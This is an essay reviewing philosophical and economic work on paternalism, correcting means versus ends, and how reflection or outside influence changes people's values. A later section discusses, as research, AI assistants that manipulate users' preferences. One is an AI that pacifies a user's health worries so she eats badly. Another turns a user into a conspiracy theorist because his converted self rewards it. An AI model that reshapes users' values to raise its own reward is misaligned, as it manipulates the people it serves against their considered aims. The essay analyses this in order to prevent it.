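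Thoma imagines two people who make the same choices. One cares only about money, and the other also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss. The same model fits both, but correcting the second person's choices overrides one of her ends. Loss aversion raises a similar question, because someone who gives losses extra weight may be reacting to how a choice is presented or may really mind losses more.

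Thoma cites some contrary evidence from studies in which the values that prospect theory assigned to outcomes matched the values people gave when no risk was involved. This suggests that the theory can separate how much people value outcomes from how they respond to risk. But the studies covered a narrow range of gambles, and a correct measure of how much the woman values money still wouldn't show whether she also minds suspense.

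For her second objection, Thoma supposes that the model measures all of a person's ends correctly. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, no matter how many he has already eaten. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 cookies or none, and would take the gamble only if the certain offer fell below 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally, but she takes the gamble unless the certain offer is above 50. They have the same ends and differ only in how much risk they accept in pursuing them. Thoma thinks both are rational and points out that both can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

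If so, debiasing makes people neutral toward risk when neither their ends nor the theory requires it. Thoma compares this to a policy-maker who forces someone to take the right-hand road when the left-hand road leads to the same place equally well. The policy-maker has respected where the person wants to go but hasn't helped him get there.

Thoma would rather find the consistent set of preferences that stays closest to the person's actual choices. If most of the woman's other choices are cautious, this may mean keeping her choice of the certain $45 and changing her choice between the two long shots. For instance, an analyst could score each sum of money by raising it to the power of 0.8. The certain $45 then scores 21.0, and the coin flip scores 19.9. Cutting both probabilities to a tenth divides both scores by ten, so the $45 still scores higher. These preferences are as consistent as the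 debiased ones but, unlike them, preserve her choice of the certain $45.

A defender of debiasing could reply that repeated caution is expensive. If the woman received a hundred such offers, always taking the certain sum would earn her $4,500. Always flipping the coin would earn her $5,000 on average, with about an 82 percent chance of earning more than $4,500. Someone who cares only about money should find this a strong argument for flipping. But the argument is much weaker for a single flip, and in either case the analyst could explain it to her and let her decide. Thoma notes that asking people how they would like to resolve their inconsistencies arguably removes the need for paternalism.

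The woman's caution is therefore hard to classify as a matter of either means or ends. It may be the way she prefers to pursue her ends, rather than a false belief about means or a further end, and Thoma thinks the usual reasons for deferring to people apply to such preferences too.

### The rational agent inside the person

Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux make a broader charge. They argue that much of behavioral economics treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they affect behavior. Economists then try to recover the inner agent's preferences and treat them as the person's own, a method the three critics call "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological basis for believing that such an agent exists.

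One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Every student could leave with either a mug or the money, so only the presentation differed. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The presentation seems a bad reason for such a large difference, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 was too low.

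Thaler and Sunstein's idealized chooser may not be able to settle such questions. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, who picks either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no formula for weighing health against pleasure. If his reasons don't favor either food and he feels drawn to the more prominent one, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

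In effect, SuperReasoner is Joe's idealized self, with changes only to his beliefs, reasoning and self-control. These are the changes that looked most like means paternalism. If even SuperReasoner has no settled preference between cake and fruit, extrapolation can't uncover one that Joe already had.

Infante and colleagues argue that if a perfectly rational being must have a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and that preference was never hidden inside Joe. They illustrate this with Leonard Savage, a statistician who wrote a classic statement of expected utility theory. When Savage first considered a famous pair of choices between gambles, his answers conflicted with his theory. He thought that he could not keep both the answers and the theory, and that a person in this position must decide between them by reflection, since deduction would usually be of little help.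 On this account, Savage's reflection may have formed a new preference instead of revealing one he already had.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to choose the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. We can safely assume that consumers would rather pay less for the same energy. This case is easy because tariffs, unlike cake and fruit, have an objective order, from cheapest to most expensive.

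### Thoma's reply

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts much of this criticism but thinks part of behavioral economics is still defensible. She agrees that economists shouldn't rely on hidden, complete preferences. If such preferences really existed in people's minds, then everyone who chose inconsistently would be acting against their better judgment, which is not believable. If they are only preferences that people would have in better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now.

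Her solution starts from people's desires about the features of their options. Customers in a cafeteria want their food to be tasty, healthy and cheap, but they need not have a complete ranking of snacks. They form a preference when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes in doing so. What counts as a mistake depends on their own desires, not on the views of an imaginary inner agent.

Thoma thinks a method that Bernheim devised with the economist Antonio Rangel suits this picture. An economist using it first sets aside choices that clearly rest on a misunderstanding, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because he thinks they contain meat. She then counts one option as better for a person than another only if he never chooses the second when the first is available. If a customer always passes over licorice, the other snacks count as better for him. If he picks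 chocolate or a banana depending on which is at eye level, the method doesn't rank them, so it gives nobody grounds to correct his choice.

Sugden doubts that the first step is always possible. It requires the economist to know how the person described the options to himself, and people may not choose by forming such descriptions. This worry seems stronger for gambles than for mince pies, since the vegetarian can tell us what he thought was in the pie. Infante and colleagues also find the method unhelpful when it leaves many options unranked. Thoma thinks these gaps are accurate, because a person's desires may be too vague to rank everything. She adds that Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by whether they expand people's opportunities, leaves gaps too.

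Thoma's reply shows that an economist can correct people's means without believing in an inner rational agent, though this approach allows far fewer corrections. Thoma is not certain that even these are acceptable. If respect for people requires us to accept their judgments about ends, even when they are wrong about what is good for them, she asks why it shouldn't also require us to accept their mistakes about means.

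### Unsettled ends

In a later paper, Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains why learning more about a person may not fill the gaps. She imagines someone choosing between three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

The renter compares two flats at a time and prefers the one with more advantages. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and closer to nature. But she also prefers C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Her preferences form a cycle, so they violate expected utility theory.

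She has no false beliefs about the flats, and she may know exactly what she likes about each of them. But she has no view about how much extra space would make up for a longer commute. An adviser who tells her that she really prefers flat E has to supply that view himself. He accepts each of her ends, but he decides for her how they compare.

Thoma grants that rational people should have consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that they already have one consistent set that is truly theirs. Economists who assume otherwise risk unknowingly filling the gaps with their own values. Thoma observes that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, just as those who debias preferences assume that people want to be neutral toward risk.

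She sees two honest ways to proceed. Economists can leave the gaps unfilled, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or fill them with values such as health, provided they do so openly and under democratic control and stop claiming merely to defer to the person. Sugden defends a version of the second approach, which he calls "regularisation". A financial adviser may need a consistent model of a client's attitude to risk to invest her savings, and he can build one that stays close to her actual answers. Similarly, the doctor with the unconscious patient has to choose some treatment. Both can use the same arithmetic as debiasing, so long as they present the result as their best approximation and not as a discovery of what the person truly prefers.

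The distinction between means and ends is still useful. Sunstein describes people who want a refrigerator that works well and costs as little as possible. Telling them the running costs only helps them get what they want. The same is true of the cheapest energy tariff and of Fred's diamond. In these cases, nobody has to weigh the person's concerns for them. At the other extreme, an official who presses longevity on an informed risk-taker is clearly overriding an end, especially if the person makes the same choice regardless of mood or framing.

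Many disputes about diet, saving, smoking and risk fall between these extremes, because they involve concerns that people have not fully weighed against each other. Extrapolation can still produce an answer in such cases. But if the renter would choose flat E after another year of thought, that shows only one way she might settle the question, not that she wanted flat E all along.

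## What happens when reflection changes a person's values

If the renter settled on flat E after another year of thought, she would have a preference she lacks today. The source of that preference determines whether someone who acted on it now could claim to be correcting only her means. Reflection can uncover an end a person already had, make a vague end specific, or create a new one.

### Uncovered, specified and created ends

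Suppose a lawyer believes she wants to become a partner in her firm. When she reflects honestly, she notices that she has twice let the application deadline pass, that she dreads the work partners do, and that she most enjoys training new staff. She concludes that she has wanted to teach for years. The evidence for this existed before she reflected, so a friend who noticed it earlier and steered her toward teaching could fairly claim to have corrected her means.

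It is harder to claim that an intervention corrects only a person's means when the end is vague. Suppose a man wants to be a good father but has never considered whether that requires earning more or being home for dinner. After some thought, he decides on dinner. A friend who got him out of the office every evening before he had thought about it would serve an end he has, but would also decide for him what it requires. The friend corrects only his means when every plausible version of the end supports the same action, such as reminding him of his daughter's birthday.

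Suppose a woman who has never cared about animals spends a year reading philosophy and comes to care about their suffering for its own sake. Before she started reading, a friend secretly replaced the meat in her freezer. If nothing she cared about then favored her later concern, the friend was not helping her with means, because she did not yet have the end that the swap served. The swap might still have been good for her or for the animals, but the friend would have to defend it on those grounds.

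People can disagree about which of these has happened. Yudkowsky treats a person's stated principles as guesses at what that person's own morality implies, so he could say that the woman uncovered a concern she already had. His case would be good if she had always thought all suffering was bad but had never thought about animals, and weak if a different, equally careful year of reading would have left her indifferent to animals and devoted to wilderness.

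Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, describes how a shift of emphasis between existing concerns would show up in someone's choices. In the model, options differ on two fixed dimensions, such as the size of a flat and the length of the commute, and deliberation gives one of them more emphasis. Someone who changes her mind must then move to an option that is better on that dimension and worse on the other. If the emphasis grows in stages, she never returns to an option she has abandoned. For example, a renter who thinks more and more about her commute may give up a large, distant flat for a medium one, and then the medium one for a small one near her office. If she goes back to the large flat, a growing emphasis on the commute cannot explain all her choices. Even if she never goes back, she may have acquired a new end, since a new love of city life could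 produce the same choices.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users in real conversations, draws similar lines. Its rules for rating conversations don't count two kinds of change as distorted values. One is clarification, in which the AI helps a user articulate values he already held but had not fully examined. The other is genuine moral learning, in which the user thinks over the AI's view and feels that the result authentically represents his values, even if his position has changed. So acquiring a new end through an AI need not be a distortion. But the rule for moral learning relies partly on how the user feels afterward, and a skillful manipulator could produce that feeling too.

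### Mary and the health plans

Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test has the same weakness, because people's judgments may depend on the nudge. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, responds by dividing nudges into three categories:

1. People have clear preferences before the nudge. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he sometimes forgets. His doctor's text messages remind him, and he is glad of them.
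2. People have a self-control problem and know it. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but has been unable to quit. Graphic pictures on cigarette packs upset him so much that he stops, and he is glad.
3. People have no clear preference beforehand, or the nudge changes the one they had, so they might be content with more than one outcome.

The test works well in the first two categories, where people welcome the nudge both before and after it. Sugden agrees about self-control but doubts that many people would admit to a problem with it. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 percent agreed that they had some self-control problem. This is weak evidence, because only 15 percent agreed strongly, and the question opened with the statement that many people believe they have such a problem.

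Mary belongs to the third category. A default rule enrolls her in a Bronze health plan, which costs less than the Silver and Gold plans but covers less and makes her pay more before the insurance begins. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world where the default is Gold, she prefers Gold and has no interest in switching. Whichever default an official chooses, Mary will agree that it made her better off.

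Sunstein concedes that the test cannot single out one plan here. He thinks it still narrows the options, since a default that Mary came to dislike would fail it. To choose among the rest, he would either investigate people's welfare directly or find out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. The second method suits a default for thousands of people. If 80 percent of informed choosers took Gold, Gold would be a sensible default. But this would be weaker evidence about Mary, who might belong to the other 20 percent or have no preference to discover.

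Sugden thinks Sunstein has misdescribed the problem. His reply, quoted by the blogger Jason Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (2018), concerns another of Sunstein's examples, a seriously ill man called Thomas. Thomas agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses how much he has to lose by refusing it, and declines if the doctor stresses how much he has to lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy with either decision. Sugden replies that the doctor may not have changed Thomas's preference permanently. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that presents the choice the other way and wish he had refused. The test therefore needs a rule about which of his judgments counts, and Thomas cannot supply it because his judgments vary with the context. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need the hidden, stable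 preferences that he considers psychologically groundless.

Mary, too, may like Bronze while comparing premiums and want Gold after seeing a friend's hospital bill. An official could check by asking her on several occasions. If her answers vary, Sugden is right about her, and her approval on any one day shows little. If she is steadily content, Sunstein's description fits her better, but her contentment is still no reason to choose Bronze over Gold, because she would be just as content with Gold.

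### Experiences that change what people care about

Mary may be able to change plans later, and she is much the same person in both worlds. Other choices change people far more. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time probably learns only what it is like, whereas new parents often reorder their life goals around the child. Some critics reply that people can learn a good deal about parenthood beforehand, for instance by caring for a much younger sibling. But even someone who could predict the experience perfectly would have to decide whether to judge it by their old preferences or their new ones.

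Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test has no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy either way. They suggest that welfare criteria may provide an answer, but they see serious questions about incommensurability, since there may be no common scale for comparing such different lives.

How much this helps depends on what welfare is. If it is whatever choosers think would make their lives go well, as Sunstein has defined it, the parent and the childless person will give different answers. To decide between them, an official needs a measure that both would accept, such as freedom from severe pain. That could settle a choice between a comfortable life and an agonizing one, but probably not between two good lives.

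In *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) explains why Paul and Sunstein's worry is serious for means paternalists. He imagines that he has no children and prefers to stay childless for the sake of his friends, his volunteering and his projects. He also knows that if he adopted a child, he would probably bond with the child so strongly that he would prefer being a parent. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of the nudge afterward, so it passes the test. Yet the government has steered him toward an end he did not have, knowing that this would change his ends.

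Pettigrew compares the test to a common way of justifying a choice, "I'll be glad I did it", which the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticized. In an example he adapts from her, Deborah wants a baby but currently has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she didn't wait, she would love the child she had and be glad she had not waited for a different one, but this is a poor reason not to wait. The test could be repaired by asking people both before and after the nudge. That would rule out the adoption nudge, but Pettigrew thinks this version still fails in other cases.

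The example of parenthood also strengthens Sobel's doubts about fully informed advisers. If a childless man's idealized self knows what being a parent is like, the extrapolator may be consulting someone who already loves his child.

### Three judges

A change in a person's values can be judged by the person before the change, the person after it, and the person as they would later be without it. Asking only before and after the change leaves out the third judge, who helps show whether approval after the change is evidence in its favor or merely one of its effects. In the table, a judge approves if they prefer the path that includes the change.

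| Case | The person now | Later, after the change | Later, without the change | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A woman who wishes she enjoyed opera takes a course and comes to love it | Approves | Approves | Approves | Settled in favor |
| An app gives its user a craving for outrage | Objects | Objects | Objects | Settled against |
| Parents make a teenager finish school | Objects | Approves | Approves | Strong evidence that he is mistaken now |
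| A man takes up gambling, expecting to enjoy it | Approves | Objects | Objects | Strong evidence that he is mistaken now |
| A woman emigrates and adopts her new country's values | Approves | Approves | Objects | The later selves cancel out, so her present wish decides |
| A government nudges a contented childless man into adopting | Objects | Approves | Objects | The later selves cancel out, and he objects now |
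| An undecided man adopts a child | No view | Approves | Objects | Open |
| A man becomes a poet and hates the life | Approves | Objects | Approves | Open, since he will regret either path |

The third judge is most useful where both later selves agree. If the teenager leaves school and later wishes he had stayed, the extra schooling can't have caused his regret, because he never got that schooling. His regret is about the best evidence there could be that he is mistaken about his own good. His parents still need to justify overriding what he wants now, but they are not relying on approval that they produced themselves.

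In the adoption nudge, each of the man's possible later selves approves of his own path. The happy parent's approval is therefore no evidence for the nudge, because the childless man would be just as pleased to have avoided it. Only the present self can break the tie, and he objects. If he had no view, the tie would remain, which is the situation Paul and Sunstein describe. Mary's situation is the same on a smaller scale.

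The two open cases at the bottom of the table correspond to Yudkowsky's *spread* (unpredictability) and *muddle* (self-contradiction). The undecided man has something like spread, because what he will want depends on a decision he has not made. The poet's case is one of muddle, because each of his later selves would prefer the other's life.

Further extrapolation sometimes reduces spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. Where too much spread and muddle remain, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. For the undecided man, the equivalent is to let him make up his own mind. This works less well for the poet, who will regret his decision even if he makes it himself. Waiting can also amount to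 a decision, for example if the undecided man will soon be too old to adopt.

### Whether the past should have a veto

If the present self breaks ties between later selves, it can block many changes it dislikes, including some the person would come to value. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have such a veto over the future. He is thinking of whole societies, and of programmers who might inspect the future their AI would produce before letting it proceed.

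Yudkowsky's example is how Americans in 1800 would have judged America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone. Other people might have been horrified that federal law had forced every state to accept one view about whether Black people were people. Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have asked whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects a much better future would also contain something that horrifies us.

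The example is persuasive because we already believe that the Americans of 1800 were wrong. If we imagine a society in 2200 that has brought back slavery and is content with it, the veto looks much more attractive. So we can't decide which judgment is right just by which came later. Slavery and bans on interracial marriage also harmed people who had no say in them, which is a non-paternalistic reason to override the earlier values. A motorcyclist who would hate to become cautious mostly endangers himself, so his objection deserves more weight.

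Yudkowsky's question still matters when only one person is involved. Many people at forty care about things that would have appalled them at fifteen. If their fifteen-year-old selves could have vetoed those changes, they could hardly have grown up.

### Pettigrew and Wilkinson on whose judgment counts

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and he thinks no single self should decide. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes that people combine their current beliefs about what will happen with a weighted average of the utilities of all these selves. He explains in *Choosing for changing selves I* that he worked out this view during a long period of wondering whether to adopt a child.

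In a simplified example, the weights given to a man's present and later selves determine whether he should adopt a child. His present self scores life as a parent at 4 and life without children at 7. If he adopts, his later self will score parenthood at 9. If he doesn't, his later self will score life without children at 7. With equal weights, adopting gets (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5 and not adopting gets 7, so he should not adopt. If the later self has three times the weight, adopting gets (4 + 27) / 4 = 7.75 and not adopting still gets 7, so he should adopt.

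This method can settle cases the table leaves open, but somebody has to choose the weights and put the scores of different selves on one scale. If the man chooses the weights, he decides how much to care about the person he will become. An official who chooses them for him makes the decision that was in dispute.

The physician and ethicist Dominic Wilkinson would protect future selves rather than give them a vote. In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (2023), he starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections, such as shared memories and character traits. These connections come in degrees, so a distant future self can be like a different person in important ways. Parfit concluded that we ought to prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong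 to do to others.

Wilkinson calls his own version identity-relative paternalism, which applies where the connections between the present and future selves are weak. In one of his cases, John becomes infatuated in his twenties with a novel about someone who makes decisions by rolling dice. He rolls dice himself and, because of the result, signs a directive refusing resuscitation. At fifty, he collapses at a party, having given up the dice long ago but never revisited the directive. Wilkinson compares this to a version in which John's husband rolls a die and asks the guests not to call an ambulance. Nobody should let the husband decide that way, and John at fifty has only weak connections to the young man who signed the directive.

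James refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he thinks it contains a tracking microchip. The principle gives less support to forcing the vaccine on him, because he might fall ill soon, when he would still be closely connected to his present self. Even where the connections are weak, Wilkinson does not think the principle always justifies intervening. He also notes that someone who accepts Parfit's view could deny that protecting a future self is paternalism, since it resembles protecting another person.

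Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, objects that the principle can forbid every option. Schantz imagines a dying oboist who can take a drug that slows the loss of hearing and dexterity but shortens life by some months. The oboist may later regret losing time with family after taking the drug, or losing music after refusing it. Either choice could harm a future self whose priorities have changed, so the principle would justify preventing both. Schantz thinks the same problem arises for nearly all significant choices.

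Wilkinson could reply that we should compare the harms and prevent the more likely or more serious one. Schantz answers that nobody can predict well enough how people's values will change. That is a good answer for the oboist but not for John, whose values have already changed and who might die because of a dice roll. Comparing the harms would also bring Wilkinson closer to Pettigrew, because it requires weighing one future self against another.

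Neither view gives independent weight to the preferences of an idealized self whom the person will never become. Pettigrew averages over selves that are part of the person's life, and Wilkinson protects future selves from actual harm. If Fred never loses his hatred of Steve, the calmer Fred never exists and has no interests that anyone could harm, though his preferences may still be good evidence about what would benefit the actual Fred.

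### AI systems that change what their users want

An AI system that serves someone's preferences may also be able to change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

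Carroll and colleagues study such cases by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes a series of actions that affect the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the actions can also change the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

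The main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially scores seeing it at −100 and never wants to see it, but after he is converted he scores it at +100 and always wants to see it. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. The total is positive by the third step, so the AI converts him.

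Three other goals that Carroll and colleagues consider correspond closely to the three judges:

- The AI can go by Bob's values at the start. It then leaves the ordinary Bob alone, but if it first meets him after his conversion, it keeps him converted and pulls him back if he starts to recover.
- It can go by his values at the end. Then his earlier objections count for nothing, and it has every reason to convert him.
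- It can go by the values he would have had without it. This protects Bob, but it gives up on helping people improve their values beyond what would have happened anyway.

The poet example in the table also comes from Carroll and colleagues, who adapted it from Parfit. An AI that acts on his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, although he would then score every step of his life at −10.

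They classify Yudkowsky's proposal as a "privileged reward", which means choosing one reward function as correct and judging everything by it. They see nothing wrong with this if it leads to good behavior, but choosing the function requires judging whose values should count. Even an AI with the right function might move the actual person's values away from it, just as helping the poet fulfill his ambition makes him lose the ambition.

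Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. The AI may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Doing nothing always meets this condition, and in Bob's case it is the only option that does. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, even assuming that the AI knows all the person's possible reward functions. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

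One of their observations also applies to the table. If we keep Bob's numbers but change the story, the same influence can seem desirable. For example, Bob might dislike the idea of studying history but would come to love it. The judges' approval follows the same pattern in both stories and in the adoption nudge. To tell education from manipulation, we need to know how the change came about, in particular whether it relied on true information and left the person able to reconsider.

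A later paper, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), examines people whose moral preferences are unstable over time and argues that how an AI should respond depends on how the change happens. If people are still learning what they prefer as they decide, the AI should aim at the preferences they eventually settle on. It should perhaps ignore other kinds of change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns, however, that a system that holds users to their past preferences serves them less and less well as their circumstances change.

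Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences and that this is not bad in itself. They propose that an AI promote a person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. One limit is on conflict among the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another is on how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences.

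That second limit would not protect Bob, because he is satisfied after his conversion. The first might not either, because a fanatic's wants and values can fit together very well. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs well grounded and to limit manipulation, and these limits are the most likely to help him. But their proposal is a sketch, and whoever builds such a system must still decide how much influence is too much.

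## Whether an outsider can tell a mistake from an end

Anyone who claims to correct only a person's means has to know that person's ends. In Sunstein's science-fiction thought experiment, the government knows them because it has direct access to all of a person's concerns. Sunstein thinks this government would not be acting paternalistically at all, since it would influence choices only by making beliefs more accurate. He suggests that governments or companies may be able to do something like this "in the fullness of time".

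In this thought experiment, people still choose for themselves. The government needs a complete list of a car buyer's concerns, such as price, safety, acceleration and what her neighbors will think. It doesn't need to know how much each concern matters to her, because she does the weighing. A system that picks the car for her, or steers her toward one, needs to know that too. If she has never decided how much extra fuel she would use for more speed, the system could not find the answer even with perfect access to her mind.

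Outsiders today mostly see what people do, and the same behavior can come from a mistake or from an end. Sunstein mentions this problem when discussing "shrouded attributes", which are product features that buyers tend to overlook. Someone who ignores a refrigerator's running costs may not have noticed them, or may not care.

### Telling people and watching what they do

A simple test is to draw people's attention to what they seem to be missing and see whether they behave differently. Sunstein describes research on bank overdraft fees that comes close to this. People who answered a survey about such fees were less likely to incur one the next month, and people who took several surveys incurred fewer fees for up to two years. Hardly anyone wants to pay an overdraft fee for its own sake, so the change suggests that they had not been thinking about the fees. In another study he cites, text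 messages reminding borrowers that a payment was due improved repayment as much as a 25 percent cut in interest did. Borrowers who had decided not to pay would have had little reason to respond to a reminder.

If people don't change their behavior after learning the facts, the result is harder to interpret. Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering each of eighty misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, then told them the average for people in similar situations and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse. So a smoker who keeps smoking after seeing the cancer rates may have accepted the risk, or may have decided that the rates don't apply to him. Asking him to estimate his own risk would help to distinguish the two. If his estimate is accurate, he isn't mistaken about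 the danger, though he may still have trouble quitting.

A change in behavior isn't conclusive either, because a reminder can make one concern stand out more than the rest. A fuel-economy label may do this to a buyer who had already taken fuel costs into account. The test works best for things like overdraft fees, where nobody seriously disputes what people want.

### Whose aims people follow when they restrict others

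People who restrict someone else's options usually believe that they are helping. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested whether they follow the other person's aims or their own. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "choice architects", who decided which options another participant, the "chooser", would have. Each menu contained three combinations of money now and money in six months, and taking more now meant getting less in total. One menu offered these options:

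- nothing now and €15 later
- €2 now and €9 later
- €4 now and €2 later

The architects could remove any options they liked, provided they left at least one.

Ambuehl and colleagues designed the experiment to exclude other motives. The architects' pay did not depend on what they did to the menu. They could send the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't need to remove it to express disapproval. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and then received the available option he had ranked highest. Removing an option therefore could not save him effort or spare him temptation.

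The architects removed the least patient option in 32.7 percent of cases, the middle one in 11.6 percent and the most patient one in 5.1 percent. About 38 percent of them never removed anything. When architects imposed a restriction, they said in 65 percent of cases that it made the chooser better off and in about a quarter that it made the chooser worse off, so most of the restrictions were paternalistic in the ordinary sense.

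A means paternalist could defend such restrictions by appealing to present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. If the architects had been trying to correct present bias, they should have interfered less when no reward was immediate. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying both payments by a week. With the delay, architects chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same. But they restricted the menus at least as much as before, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

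This result rules out only one kind of mistake, and the architects might still have thought that choosers were careless. In another version of the experiment, the chooser received both payments on the same day, one in euros and one in an invented currency whose exchange rate only he knew. An architect had no basis for objecting to how the chooser valued the two payments, but the chooser could still make a mistake when ranking the options. Architects restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful in 11.7 percent of these cases, compared with 26.0 percent in the main experiment. So more than half of the restrictions they considered helpful there probably depended on disagreeing with the chooser's preferences about time, rather than on doubting his ability to act on them.

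The architects gave some weight to the chooser's aims. In some rounds they learned whether he described himself as patient or impatient, and as happy with this or often regretful. On average, they let an impatient chooser who was happy with his impatience take €0.31 more immediately than one who often regretted his decisions. A means paternalist ought to draw this distinction, but the difference was small compared with the largest immediate payment on the menu, which was €5.

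When architects knew nothing about the chooser, they relied on what they knew about themselves. Ambuehl and colleagues found that, among architects who restricted menus at all, the most patient capped the immediate payment about €1 lower than the least patient did. This pattern fits architects who hold others to their own ideals. If they had instead been protecting others from temptations they gave in to themselves, the least patient would have been the strictest. When every architect had to pick a single option for the chooser, those who had never restricted a menu also tended to choose for others as they chose for themselves, so they differed from the rest mainly in their willingness to interfere.

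The architects overestimated how much other people resembled them, though it can be reasonable to use your own preferences as a guide to a stranger's if you have nothing else to go on. The least patient architects expected unrestricted choosers to take about €1.30 more right away than the most patient architects expected. As a result, among architects who restricted choices, 29.5 percent of the most patient quarter affected more people than they realized, compared with 9.0 percent of the least patient quarter. An official with similar beliefs could sincerely think she was preventing a few mistakes while overriding what many people wanted.

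The sums were small, and an experienced doctor or financial adviser may know much more about the people she advises. Still, participants' views on real policies followed the same pattern. For example, lighter drinkers were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in a neighboring country, where the taxes would affect only other people.

### Correcting a false belief and removing a choice

Ignorance of other people's ends explains only part of this behavior. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) removed that ignorance in *Free to Fail?*, which recruited 8,004 Americans for one study and 6,033 for another. Each participant, or "spectator", made a decision about a worker who could have either $4 for certain or a gamble that paid $10 or nothing with equal probability. The worker was wrong about the odds and was going to take the gamble. The spectator was told that the worker would prefer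 the $4 if he knew the true odds.

This is much like Fred's request for the wrong box. Some spectators could tell the worker the correct odds and let him choose. Others could only take the choice away and give him the $4. Either intervention would get him what he would want if informed, but in the first study, 86 to 88 percent were willing to tell him the odds and only 30 to 34 percent were willing to choose for him. It made little difference whether the worker had miscalculated the odds or had received false information.

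Uncertainty about the worker's preference can't explain this gap, because the spectators knew his preference in both cases. The gap supports Cholbi and Waldron's view that there can be something wrong with how a paternalist corrects someone's means, even when she is right about his ends. It doesn't prove them right, since most people could be mistaken, but it does show that many people would not accept force just because an extrapolation was accurate.

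In the second study, Bartling and colleagues added a group of spectators who had to choose for the worker between the $4 and the gamble. About 70 percent gave him the $4. The other 30 percent gave him the gamble, although they knew he would reject it if he understood the odds.

Some of these spectators may have noticed that the gamble pays $5 on average and decided that the worker was too cautious. They would then have been doing what a behavioral economist does when she "corrects" a person's caution to match expected value. Others may have gone by their own taste for risk, since spectators who described themselves as less willing to take risks were more likely to give the $4. Still others may have been deferring to the worker too, but to what he was about to choose instead of what he would have chosen if informed.

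Bartling and colleagues interpret the answers differently. They assume that spectators care about the worker's welfare, his freedom to choose, or both, and they infer the following types by comparing the three groups:

| What the spectator cares about | Tells him the odds | Gives him the $4 by force | Estimated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
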